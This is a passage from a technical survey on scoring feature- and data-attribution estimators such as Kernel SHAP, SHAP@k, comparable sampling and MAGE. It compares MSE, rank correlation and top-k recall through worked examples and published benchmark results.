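When several features share the k-th highest reference value, more than one set is correct. Kolpaczki and colleagues call a set of k features eligible if no other set of that size has a higher total reference value, and compute recall against the eligible set that overlaps most with the estimate's. There is no need to list the eligible sets. If A contains the features above the k-th highest value and B contains those equal to it, then

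$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\hat K\cap A|+\min\left(|\hat K\cap B|,\;k-|A|\right)}{k}$$

In the earlier example with twelve passages, two have a Shapley value of 1/2 and the others have 0. With k = 3, any set that includes both important passages has a recall of 1. But even a set with neither has a recall of 1/3, because any passage with a value of 0 can fill the third place on the list. The expected recall of a random choice is 0.5, twice the usual k/n, so the rescaled score should use 0.5 instead.

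Ties in the estimate need a different rule. If LASSO finds three of the five most important features among 14 and gives the other 11 a value of zero, two places in the estimated top five remain. Filling them at random would add 2 × 2/11 correct features on average, for an expected recall of 0.67. Filling them by column order could give a recall anywhere from 0.6 to 1, depending on how the columns were arranged.

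Near-ties are more common than exact ties and make recall unreliable when the reference is noisy. Suppose the third and fourth features in the constructed example have exact values of 0.16 and 0.15, and each reference value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reference would put these two features in the wrong order about 24% of the time. In those cases, even the exact attribution would have a recall of 0.67, so a miss at this boundary is only weak evidence about the estimator's accuracy.

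The evaluator can treat such features as tied by expanding B to include every feature whose reference value is not reliably different from the k-th. The standard error of a difference between two reference values is 0.014 here, so a band of two standard errors on either side of 0.16 includes features 3 and 4. Recall then rises to 1 for the set 1, 2, 4 and to 0.67 for the set 1, 4, 5, but stays at 0.67 for the other two incorrect sets. If the band includes most of the features, the reference has no clear top k, and the share captured is more informative than recall.

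### Stopping once the set is clear

An estimator that only has to find the top k features can stop sampling a feature once it is clear whether that feature is in the top k. Kariyappa and colleagues developed this idea using research on multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Here each feature is a machine, and each play samples one of the feature's marginal contributions.

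Their method, SHAP@k, computes a confidence interval for each feature:

$$\alpha_i=\hat\phi_i-z\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m_i}},\qquad \beta_i=\hat\phi_i+z\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m_i}}$$

Here mᵢ is the number of contributions sampled so far for feature i, and σᵢ is their standard deviation. The multiplier z is large enough that, for a normally distributed estimate, the interval misses the exact value with a probability of at most δ/n. After some initial samples for every feature, the method repeats these steps:

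1. Choose the k features with the highest estimates.
2. Find h, the chosen feature with the lowest lower bound, and ℓ, the omitted feature with the highest upper bound.
3. Stop if β_ℓ − α_h is no more than a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, sample another contribution for h and for ℓ.

In a constructed case with k = 3 and ε = 0.02, feature 1 has an interval from 0.23 to 0.39, feature 2 from 0.19 to 0.25, feature 3 from 0.155 to 0.175, and feature 4 from 0.13 to 0.17. All the other intervals end below 0.13. Features 3 and 4 are h and ℓ, and their intervals overlap by 0.015, which is less than ε, so the method stops. A simpler rule would continue until no interval was wider than 0.02. Feature 1 alone would need 64 times as many samples, although it already clearly belongs in the top three.

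The stopping rule comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that the inclusion-exclusion error is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To see why, suppose that every interval contains the exact value. For any chosen feature i and omitted feature j,

$$\phi_j\le\beta_j\le\beta_\ell\le\alpha_h+\varepsilon\le\alpha_i+\varepsilon\le\phi_i+\varepsilon$$

Therefore, no omitted feature can exceed a chosen one by more than ε. Each of the n intervals fails with probability at most δ/n, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ.

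Kariyappa and colleagues define an acceptable set more weakly than this, limiting only how far a chosen feature can fall below the boundary. With ε = 0.01, their definition would accept the set of features 2, 3 and 4 in the table, which omits the most important feature. Their stopping rule prevents this omission as long as the intervals contain the true values.

The guarantee does not ensure high recall. With ε = 0.02, the method could return the set 1, 2, 4 every time and have a recall of 0.67. An evaluator who wants to score SHAP@k by recall should set ε below the gap at the boundary, though this can require many more model calls.

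The assumption that estimates are normally distributed is a more serious limitation. An average of many samples is usually close to normal, but an average of a few may not be. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output in 5% of the sampled subsets and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.05. In about 21% of runs, the first 30 samples would all be zero. The measured standard deviation would be zero too, so the interval would contain only zero and miss the true value. The warm-up rounds in Kolpaczki and colleagues' experiments reduce this risk but do not remove it.

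Another weakness is that each interval's error rate applies to a single check after a fixed number of samples. SHAP@k checks repeatedly and stops the first time the condition holds, so it has more chances to stop because of a lucky fluctuation, and the interval formula does not correct for this. The evaluator can test the guarantee on small inputs with exact references by setting δ to 0.05, for example, and counting how often the inclusion-exclusion error exceeds ε.

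Kariyappa and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks that predict credit decisions. They looked for the four features that contributed most to each rejection, with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The table gives the average number of model calls before stopping. Sampling SHAP draws contributions for each feature separately.

| Data set (features) | Kernel SHAP, simple rule | Kernel SHAP, overlap rule | Sampling SHAP, simple rule | Sampling SHAP, overlap rule |
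|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (61) | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| HELOC (23) | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI credit approval (15) | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

The overlap rule reduced the number of calls by factors of 1.2 to 14.2. The gains were generally larger for Sampling SHAP, which can direct new samples to the two features at the boundary. Kernel SHAP estimates all features together, so the rule can save calls only by stopping earlier.

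However, the 11 features in Give Me Some Credit have only 2,048 subsets, and evaluating all of them would have given the exact top four with fewer calls than any of these methods. With 15 features, there are 32,768 subsets, so the overlap rule uses fewer calls than exact computation but the simple rule does not. The savings are most convincing on the two larger data sets, where evaluating every subset would take millions of calls or more. The paper reports calls and running time but not how often the chosen sets were right.

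SHAP@k runs until it meets a stopping condition, so the number of calls it uses varies across test examples. To compare it with other methods at a fixed budget, the evaluator can interrupt it after T calls and score the set it has chosen so far. The guarantee does not apply to runs interrupted before they meet the stopping condition.

### Recovering known confounders

Sometimes the evaluator knows which features should be in the top k because they generated the data. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study confounders, which are variables, such as the stage of a cancer, that affect both who receives a treatment and how well those people do. Its value function is the negative of the average bias left in an estimated treatment effect after adjusting only for the variables in S. Each call fits a new prediction to the data, so computing exact attributions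 for just 11 variables took seven and a half hours, or about 13 seconds per call.

Their main score, confounder recovery, is recall at k, with k set to the number of true confounders. They rank variables by absolute value because a confounder can bias the result in either direction. They also report the share of the estimated absolute attribution that goes to true confounders. The share captured, described above, instead adds up reference values for the features the estimate chose.

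Noise can affect these two scores very differently. In a constructed case, 40 confounders have exact values of 0.01 and 60 other variables have exact values of 0. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.003, confounder recovery would be about 0.92, but the confounders would receive only about 74% of the absolute attribution because the small errors on the other 60 variables add up.

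With 1,024 calls, Regression MSR and Kernel SHAP recovered confounders more reliably than MSR, a plain sampling estimator that reuses each call for every variable. The difference grew with the number of variables. Brockschmidt and colleagues then varied the number of calls for problems with 25, 50, 75 and 100 variables, and found that more calls improved recovery. With 200 variables, recovery was still improving but remained lower than in the smaller problems.

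In the problems with 25 to 100 variables, 40% of the variables were confounders, so a random ranking would have an expected recovery of 0.4. An estimator that spread the attribution evenly would also give the confounders 40% of the total. Rescaling both scores would make the remaining differences easier to judge.

The larger problems were harder for at least two reasons. First, 1,024 calls provide about 41 calls per variable with 25 variables but only about five with 200. Second, the simulation divides a roughly constant total bias among more confounders as the number of variables grows, so each confounder has a smaller attribution and is harder to distinguish from noise. Fixing the number of calls per variable would remove only the first difference.

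Even an exact attribution might miss some confounders because, as Brockschmidt and colleagues point out, a variable's positive and negative contributions to the bias can cancel, leaving it with a Shapley value of zero. Low recovery could therefore come from the value function or from limited data, in which case more model calls would not help. With 11 variables, the researchers could compute exact values, and both the exact attribution and an estimate from 128 calls gave the largest values to the three true confounders.

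## Why the measures can favour different estimates, and which to go by

MSE, rank correlation and top-k recall often agree on which estimator is best, but not always. In a constructed example, an input has six features with reference values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, and the user wants to know the two most important. Three estimators return these values:

| Estimate | Values | MSE | Spearman | Recall at 2 |
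|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.15, 0.06, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 | 0.0152 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.50, 0.30, 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.0062 | 0.43 | 1 |
| C | 0.50, 0.20, 0.21, 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Estimate C has the lowest MSE but is the only one that selects a wrong feature. Estimate A ranks every feature correctly but has the highest MSE. An evaluator who reported only one measure could recommend either estimate, depending on the measure.

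### Shrinkage, small features and the top-k boundary

Estimate A is exactly half the reference. Halving does not change the order, so Spearman correlation and recall are perfect, but it produces large errors on the features with the largest values. The first feature accounts for 69% of A's MSE. For Shapley values, checking the total would reveal the error, because A's values add up to 0.525 instead of 1.05. Doubling them gives the exact attribution. In practice, though, shrinkage is rarely this uniform, and leave-one-out values have no known total to compare with.

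Estimate B gets the two largest values exactly right and reverses the order of the other four. These four features hold only 24% of the total attribution, but Spearman correlation gives their positions as much weight as those at the top, so it falls to 0.43. Recall at 2 is still perfect because the estimate ranks none of the four above the second feature. Similarly, on large inputs, PolySHAP identified the five most important features well but had a lower Spearman correlation than its competitors.

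Estimate C has only two errors, −0.10 and 0.09, but they swap the second and third features. Swapping any two neighbours in a list of six lowers Spearman correlation by just 0.06, but this swap also moves a feature out of the top two, which halves the recall. The mistake is serious because the omitted feature has a reference value of 0.30 and its replacement only 0.12. But if the user wanted three features, C would have perfect recall and B would score 0.67.

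A low enough MSE rules out all such mistakes. Two features whose reference values differ by g can change places only if their errors differ by at least g. The squared error is smallest when each feature is off by g/2, which adds g²/(2n) to the MSE. In the example, the second and third features are 0.18 apart, so any estimate with an MSE below 0.0027 has the right top two. C's MSE is just above this. The smallest gap in the whole list is 0.01, so the full order is guaranteed only if the MSE is below about 0.000008, over 300 times lower. Conflicts between the measures are therefore mostly a problem at small budgets, where errors are still large compared with the gaps.

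### Errors that move together

Two estimators can have the same average error on every feature and still differ in how often they rank the features in the wrong order. Errors that raise every estimate in a run by the same amount don't change the order, but if one feature's estimate tends to be too high when another's is too low, the two features swap places more often.

Kolpaczki and colleagues work this out for estimators that sample one marginal contribution per feature in each of M rounds and average them. Write Δᵢ for the contribution sampled for feature i and σᵢ for its standard deviation. The difference between two estimates is approximately normal when M is large, so for features with φᵢ > φⱼ, the chance of getting them in the wrong order is about

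$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),\qquad \sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected MSE is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}]=\frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2$$

The covariance appears only in the first formula, so a positive covariance makes the difference between the two estimates less variable but leaves the MSE unchanged.

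The effect can be large. In a constructed example, two features' attributions differ by 0.05, each feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the estimator samples 25 contributions per feature. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.04, regardless of the correlation between the two estimates.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
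|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.078 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.057 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.3% |

With independent errors, the estimator would need 250 samples per feature instead of 25 to reduce the chance to 0.3%.

Without ties, the expected Kendall correlation is 1 minus twice the average chance that the estimate puts a pair of features in the wrong order, taken over all pairs. Top-k recall depends only on pairs with one feature inside the reference's top k and one outside. With 14 features and k = 3, these are 33 of the 91 pairs. The probability of choosing a wrong top-k set is at most the sum of the chances that each of these pairs is in the wrong order. Kolpaczki and colleagues use this bound in their proof.

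The correlation depends on how the estimator samples subsets. In the earlier example, passages three and seven both state the colour, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is present. Permutation sampling gives a contribution of 1 to whichever of the two comes first and 0 to the other. Their contributions therefore have a correlation of −1, and the difference between them is always 1 or −1.

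Comparable sampling, the scheme of Kolpaczki and colleagues, instead uses one shared subset per round. Passages three and seven each contribute 1 if the other is not in the subset and 0 if it is. In a third of rounds neither is in the subset, so both contribute 1. In another third both are in it, so both contribute 0. The correlation between their contributions is 1/3, and the variance of the difference falls from 1 to 1/3. The variance of each passage's contribution is 1/4 under both schemes.

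Permutation sampling has this disadvantage more generally. The contributions in one permutation always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so when one feature gets more credit, the others together get less. If all twelve passages had equally variable contributions, the average correlation between two of them would be −1/11.

Comparable sampling can produce negative correlations. Kolpaczki and colleagues only conjecture that the correlations are usually positive, mainly when a feature's contribution depends on how many other features are present. In a constructed example, one passage raises the output by 1 only if a glossary is present, and another does so only if the glossary is absent. With a shared subset, exactly one of them contributes in every round, so their contributions have a correlation of −1, compared with −1/3 under permutation sampling.

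An evaluator who has already run each estimator several times can measure the effect without more model calls. For the two features on either side of the top-k boundary, the evaluator computes the difference between their estimates in each run, then takes the standard deviation of these differences across runs. If the estimator is roughly unbiased, the evaluator can divide the gap between the features' reference values by this standard deviation and look up the result in a normal table.

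### Comparable sampling against permutation sampling

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested whether a low MSE also means a low inclusion-exclusion error. They computed exact reference values by evaluating every subset and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

With 14 features, a round of comparable sampling takes 15 calls and a permutation takes 14, so by the formula for expected MSE, comparable sampling should have an MSE about 7% higher at the same budget. The measured MSEs were nearly equal, as expected, but comparable sampling had a clearly lower inclusion-exclusion error.

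The two best estimators on both MSE and inclusion-exclusion error were Kernel SHAP and Stratified SVARM, which groups the sampled subsets by size and averages the outputs within each group. Their order also depended on the measure, as the one with the lower MSE had the higher inclusion-exclusion error. The variants of comparable sampling did less well on MSE, but hardly any method beat them at finding the top k features.

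A second experiment separates the effect of correlation from that of saving calls. It compares three versions of a sampler that all take two calls per contribution. The first draws a separate subset for each feature, the second draws separate subsets of the same size, and the third uses one subset for all features. A single feature's contributions have the same distribution in all three versions, so the expected MSE should be the same too. The inclusion-exclusion error fell from each version to the next, which is good evidence that correlation helps. However, the largest improvement came when the researchers then evaluated the shared subset once per round instead of once per feature. This nearly doubles the number of contributions per call and would lower the MSE as well.

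Comparable sampling also reduced the number of calls needed to satisfy SHAP@k's stopping rule. On German credit data with 20 features, the average fell by 25%, from 21,939 to 16,437. On nine other problems, it fell by 9% to 22%. A shared subset lets the method sample two features with three calls instead of four, which alone could explain reductions of up to 25%. Correlation may have contributed little, because the rule uses a separate confidence interval for each feature, and correlation does not make these intervals narrower.

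A rule based on the variance of the difference between two features' estimates could save many more samples. With a correlation of 0.9 between the estimates and the same multiplier z, it would need a twentieth as many samples as separate intervals to confirm that one feature's attribution is larger than the other's.

### Whether the leaders change across 100 problems

The shapiq benchmark of Muschalik and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, including explaining single predictions, measuring how much each data set contributes to a model, and choosing which models to combine. They recorded which estimator was best by MSE and which was best by precision at 5.

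The same two families of estimators did best on both measures, and which family led depended much more on the task than on the measure. Kernel SHAP and its relatives, which all fit a regression, did best at explaining single predictions and the uncertainty of predictions. Estimators that group subsets by size did best at valuing training data and selecting models.

Muschalik and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between tasks. More training data usually produces a better model, whichever data is added, so a subset's size predicts much of its value, and grouping by size removes this variation. By contrast, the prediction for a single input can jump when one particular feature appears, whatever the subset's size. They also found that the regression methods became less accurate when the output depended on combinations of many features.

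These results are consistent with Kernel SHAP and Stratified SVARM swapping ranks when the measure changes. When one family suits a task much better, its errors are smaller in every respect, so the choice of measure hardly matters, but it matters more when two estimators are close in accuracy. Summarising results by family can also hide changes in rank within a family.

Precision at 5 is not very informative for some of the benchmark problems because they have too few features. Muschalik and colleagues list 100 problems, 18 of which have only eight features. Choosing five of eight features at random gives an expected precision of 0.625, and 256 calls are enough to evaluate every subset.

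### When a few large attributions dominate the error

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper conflict, between squared error and LDS. It attributes a model's outputs to its training examples. Each attribution measures how the output on one test example would respond to a small change in the weight of one training example. The attributions form a matrix with one row per test example and one column per training example.

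Computing a row exactly requires a backward pass through the entire training run, which takes about as much computation as the training. Such a pass can also return any weighted sum of rows. MAGE and SPELL, the two methods that Chen and colleagues propose, choose a limited number of weighted sums to measure. They then estimate each row by the closest combination of these sums. MAGE chooses the sums to minimise the squared error over the whole matrix. SPELL first scales the rows to about the same length, so that each test example has a similar influence on the choice. (A row's length is the square root of its sum of squares.)

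The table shows their results for 500 test examples and 100 backward passes. CIFAR-10 is the image task described earlier, and TinyStories is a collection of simple stories on which they fine-tuned a small language model. Relative error is the square root of the normalised error for the whole matrix. The LDS comes from 300 models, each retrained without a random 1% of the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, relative error | CIFAR-10, LDS | TinyStories, relative error | TinyStories, LDS |
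|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Random weighted sums | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Principal components | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 100 single rows | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Exact matrix | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

MAGE has the lowest relative error on both tasks, and SPELL has the highest LDS. The principal-components method has the second-lowest relative error but the worst LDS. On CIFAR-10, measuring 100 single rows gives more than five times MAGE's relative error and practically the same LDS.

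Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in row length. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 test examples, the longest row is hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of the rows contains 99.2% of the sum of squares. Relative error therefore depends almost entirely on this quarter, whereas LDS weights every test example equally. With 500 passes, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the longest quarter but only 0.35 on the shortest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59 respectively. The exact matrix scored 0.88 on the shortest quarter, so those test examples were predictable.

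Unequal weighting explains only part of the disagreement. When every test example counts equally, MAGE still has a lower mean relative error than SPELL (0.447 against 0.584), but its average LDS is also lower (about 0.64 against 0.70). This is probably because large errors reduce LDS disproportionately. By the paper's approximations, a row of these estimates with a relative error of r has an LDS of roughly √(1 − r²) times the best possible score. An error of 0.5 lowers the score by only about 13%, while an error of 0.88 lowers it by more than half. SPELL has moderate errors throughout, whereas MAGE is almost exact on half of the test examples and has errors of nearly 0.9 on the rest.

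The same conflict can arise with input features if an evaluator sums squared errors over prompts whose attributions differ greatly in size. Rank correlations computed separately for each prompt would then favour a different estimator for reasons unrelated to the order of the features. Computing the normalised error for each prompt is a quick way to check whether this is happening.

### Matching the measure to the use

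The best measure is usually the one that most closely matches what the user will do with the attribution. The evaluator may therefore need to process the estimates as the user will before scoring them. For example, suppose the six features are sources that share one dollar in proportion to their attributions. With estimate A, every source would get the right amount, because halving all the values does not change their proportions. With C, 9 cents would go to the wrong sources, and with B, 18 cents would. An evaluator using raw MSE would have rejected A, the only estimate that splits the dollar correctly. For payments, the evaluator should convert both the estimate and the reference to shares and then compute the mean absolute error.

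A's halved values matter when users read the numbers in the units of the model's output, for example to claim that a passage raised the log-probability of an answer by 0.5. They also matter when users compare passages from different prompts, since another prompt's estimates may not be halved. In both cases, MSE or its square root is the right choice.

Users who add attributions together also need to score the sums, because correlated errors tend to cancel when features are compared but build up when attributions are added. Suppose five passages come from the same website, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.09 if the errors are independent and 0.19 if they have a correlation of 0.9, although the MSE of the individual estimates is the same. A sampler that orders features well can therefore be bad at giving credit to groups. Permutation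 sampling has an advantage for sums, since its estimates always add up to the correct total.

None of the three measures is enough for predicting what happens when several parts are removed together. Chen and colleagues consider squared error suitable for valuing training data and LDS suitable for predicting the effect of removing it. For input features, this prediction has to be tested on new masked inputs, because even an exact attribution may poorly predict the model's outputs on them.

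Fewer people need a full ranking than the popularity of Spearman correlation suggests. Researchers need one to study whether two models rely on the same features in the same order. So does someone who deletes words from a prompt one at a time, starting with the least important, until the answer changes. Even in these cases, the evaluator should leave features with no effect out of the correlation. A top-weighted measure is better for someone who reads passages from the top of the ranking until they find the evidence.

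Recall at k and the share captured are the natural measures for a short list. Someone looking for a planted document also needs the inclusion-exclusion error, because checking a harmless passage takes little time, but a list that omits the planted one may mislead them. The error would show this omission if the planted passage had a large attribution.

For pruning, k is the number of features the user keeps, which may be most of the input. The evaluator can also run the model on the estimate's top k and on the reference's top k, and compare the outputs. This takes two model calls, and the second is the same for every estimator. This comparison can show that a low recall is harmless. In the example with two passages stating the same colour, those passages are the reference's top two. Keeping one of them and an unrelated passage gives a recall of 0.5, but the output is still 1.

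Kolpaczki and colleagues also advise users who only want the top k features to consider estimators designed to find them. Judging by MSE alone would tend to rule these estimators out, because by design they use few calls on features that are clearly in or out of the top k.

### One headline measure or all three

Choosing a single headline measure in advance makes it possible to reach a decision and prevents evaluators from picking the most flattering result afterwards. If two estimators were equally good and the three measures were independent, any given estimator would lead on at least one measure in seven comparisons out of eight. The real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but authors who choose a measure after seeing the results can often find one that favours their method.

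Combining the measures into one score does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. In the six-feature example, A has the best average rank across the three measures (1.8, against 2.0 for C and 2.2 for B). Counting MSE twice would put C first.

Reporting all three measures takes no extra model calls and serves different readers. Lenders know that they need four reasons for each rejection, but the developers of a general software package cannot know whether its users want payments, rankings or short lists. Together, the scores also help to diagnose problems. A high MSE with a high Spearman correlation suggests that the scale is wrong, which may be easy to correct. High recall with a low Spearman correlation often means that features with small attributions are in the wrong order. If MSE is low but recall is poor, the evaluator should check whether the features at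 the boundary are nearly tied.

These arguments are compatible. The evaluator can name one measure in advance, based on the intended use, to decide the comparison, and report the other two alongside it. If either of those strongly favours another estimator, it is worth finding out why before recommending the winner.

It also helps to publish the estimates and the reference themselves. Running six estimators ten times at each of five budgets, on 30 test examples with 14 features, produces 126,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. Readers with a different use in mind can then compute their own measure without running the model again.

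## Averaging over a small set of test examples

Users care about how an estimator performs on inputs in general, so the evaluator averages its scores over several test examples. The evaluator often uses only ten or so, because each needs its own reference, which takes many model calls to compute. The reliability of the average depends mostly on how much the examples differ, and running the estimator more often on the same examples does not reduce that difference.

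### Two sources of spread

Scores vary between examples because some inputs are harder than others. They also vary between runs on the same example if the estimator is randomised. If the evaluator draws N examples at random and runs the estimator R times on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{N R}$$

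where σ_between is the standard deviation of the examples' expected scores and σ_within is the standard deviation between runs on one example. In a constructed case, these are 0.10 and 0.05.

| Examples | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.035 | ±0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.032 | ±0.07 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.016 | ±0.03 |

Repeated runs cannot replace additional examples. Running the same ten examples ten times each instead of once reduces the standard error by only 9%, and no number of runs would bring it below 0.0316. Running fifty examples once each reduces it by more than half and takes half as many runs in total.

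To compute the standard error for the second row, the evaluator first averages the runs on each example, then divides the standard deviation of these ten averages by √10. The result includes both the spread between examples and the spread between runs. Treating all 100 scores as independent is a common mistake, and would give a standard error of 0.011, about a third of the correct value.

Two runs per example are enough to estimate the two sources of variance separately. The variance between runs on the same example, averaged over the examples, estimates σ²_within. The variance of the examples' averages, minus σ²_within/R, estimates σ²_between. Noise in an example's reference counts towards σ²_between, because every run on that example shares it.

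Extra runs are still worthwhile if they take few calls compared with the reference. Suppose that a reference takes C model calls and one run takes c. For a fixed total number of calls, the standard error is smallest when

$$R=\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

In the constructed case, with C = 100,000 and c = 1,000, this gives five runs per example. A total of 2.1 million calls is enough for 20 examples with five runs each, but not for 21 examples with even one run each. The four extra runs per example reduce the standard error from 0.025 to 0.023.

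This assumes that the examples represent a larger population. If an evaluator only wants to know which estimator is more accurate on ten particular prompts, the spread between prompts doesn't matter, and more runs are what the evaluator needs.

### How much inputs differ in published experiments

SHAP@k samples until its stopping rule is met, so the number of calls varies from run to run. Kolpaczki and colleagues report the average number of calls over 200 runs for ten tasks, where the goal is to find the top five features. In the global tasks, the value function is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of the features. This function is the same in every run, so only the sampling differs. The local tasks explain single predictions, and each run draws a new input. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported means and standard errors.

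| Task (features) | Mean calls | Standard error | Standard error / mean | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, global (20) | 21,939 | 336 | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| Adult, global (14) | 38,998 | 1,247 | 3% | 0.5 |
| Adult, local (14) | 18,464 | 4,391 | 24% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, local (14) | 135,851 | 39,335 | 29% | 4.1 |
| Sentiment, local (14) | 626,346 | 188,125 | 30% | 4.2 |

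The Adult census data appear in both forms, and the relative standard error is more than seven times as large when the input changes. The models and value functions also differ, so the inputs may not explain the whole increase, but Kolpaczki and colleagues point to the large variation in difficulty between inputs. Under the stopping rule, an input whose gap at the top-k boundary is a tenth as large as another's could need up to 100 times as many samples.

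Reducing the standard error for sentiment to 3% of the mean would take about 20,000 runs if the spread stayed the same. This is probably not worth the effort, because 14 features have only 16,384 subsets, and the average run used 38 times as many calls as there are subsets.

These standard errors also show which differences between methods are reliable. On the German credit data, comparable sampling reduced the average number of calls by about 13 times the standard error of the difference. On the sentiment task, it reduced the average by 58,085 calls, but the standard error of that difference is about 245,000 if the two methods' runs were independent. Greedy CMCS had an even lower average on this task, 447,252, but its lead is also too small to be reliable. If the methods had explained the same 200 inputs, comparing them input by input might have shown which needed fewer calls on average.

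At the other extreme, Liaw and colleagues ran repeated trials of their sketching experiment on one prompt, the one with twelve passages. Repeated trials do test the randomness of their algorithm. They prove that, for any one sufficiently stable value function, all the estimates are accurate with probability 0.99 over the random directions. If 100 trials on this prompt had all been accurate, the failure rate on it would probably be below 3%.

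But one prompt can't show how much results vary between prompts. The theorem depends on stability, and other prompts may be less stable, for instance if they are longer or if several passages supply the answer together. The experiment, which Liaw and colleagues describe as a small retrieval task, shows that the method can work on a real language model, but not how often it would work on a user's prompts.

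### Means and medians

Suppose one estimator has an error of 0.01 on nine test examples and 1.0 on the tenth, while another has an error of 0.05 on all ten. The first is more accurate on nine of the ten examples, but its mean error is 0.109, more than twice the second's. Its median error is 0.01, a fifth of the second's.

The mean is the better guide if harm grows in proportion to the error, as when the estimates are used to divide a payment. The median describes the typical user's experience but doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are. An estimator could fail completely on four examples out of ten without any effect on its median error.

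A small set may also miss rare failures. If the first estimator fails on 10% of all inputs, there is a 35% chance that ten random examples will include no failures. Even with no failures in ten examples, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. With no failures in fifty examples, that limit drops to about 6%.

Musco and Witter report the mean and quartiles of the normalised error over 100 runs. The input being explained appears to vary between runs, since Musco and Witter mention choosing it with random seeds. The table gives some of their results at ten model calls per feature, in thousandths. Library Kernel SHAP is the optimised version in the SHAP library, and Permutation SHAP is the library's version of permutation sampling.

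| Data set | Estimator | Mean | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Library Kernel SHAP | 10.4 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| Adult | Permutation SHAP | 13.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Adult | Leverage SHAP | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Diabetes | Library Kernel SHAP | 7.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Diabetes | Permutation SHAP | 8.5 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Diabetes | Leverage SHAP | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
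| NHANES | Library Kernel SHAP | 7.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| NHANES | Permutation SHAP | 5.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| NHANES | Leverage SHAP | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

On the Adult data, Permutation SHAP has lower error than library Kernel SHAP at every quartile, but a higher mean error. Its mean is more than twice its third quartile, so a few runs must have had very large errors. The worst quarter of the runs accounts for at least 80% of the total error. Some of these runs may involve inputs whose attributions are all close to zero, which makes normalised error unstable. On four of the eight data sets, one of these two estimators has the lower mean error and the other has the lower median error.

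Leverage SHAP has a lower mean and median error than library Kernel SHAP on every data set except the smallest, where the budget covers all subsets and the two tie. The size of its advantage depends on whether the mean or the median is used. On the Adult data, Kernel SHAP's mean error is 2.5 times Leverage SHAP's, and its median error is 4.8 times Leverage SHAP's. Musco and Witter summarise the improvement as a 50% reduction in error, based on ratios of means over several budgets. At ten calls per feature, the ratio of Leverage SHAP's mean error to Kernel SHAP's averages 0.45 over the seven larger data sets, and the ratio of medians averages 0.39.

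They show quartiles because the errors are so skewed that the mean minus one standard deviation is negative, which makes no sense as the lower end of a range of errors. Quartiles describe the spread between runs better than the standard deviation does, but neither shows how precise the average is. That requires a standard error or a confidence interval.

### What average ranks leave out

Rundel and colleagues rank seven estimators by normalised error on each of 15 problems, with 30 random seeds per problem. They count these as 450 separate instances, which suggests that the input being explained changes with the seed. The table shows ShapleyOG's average rank on some of the problems, where 1 is the best rank.

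| Problem (features) | 256 calls | 1,024 calls | 4,096 calls | 8,192 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires (13) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | – |
| Film reviews (14) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Adult (14) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Crime (101) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over 14 problems | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

OddSHAP, the closest competitor to ShapleyOG, has an average rank between 2.0 and 2.6 over the same 14 problems. On the crime data, ShapleyOG's average rank rounds to 1.0, so it came first on at least 29 of the 30 seeds. A single extreme error cannot produce this result, which is strong evidence of a consistent lead.

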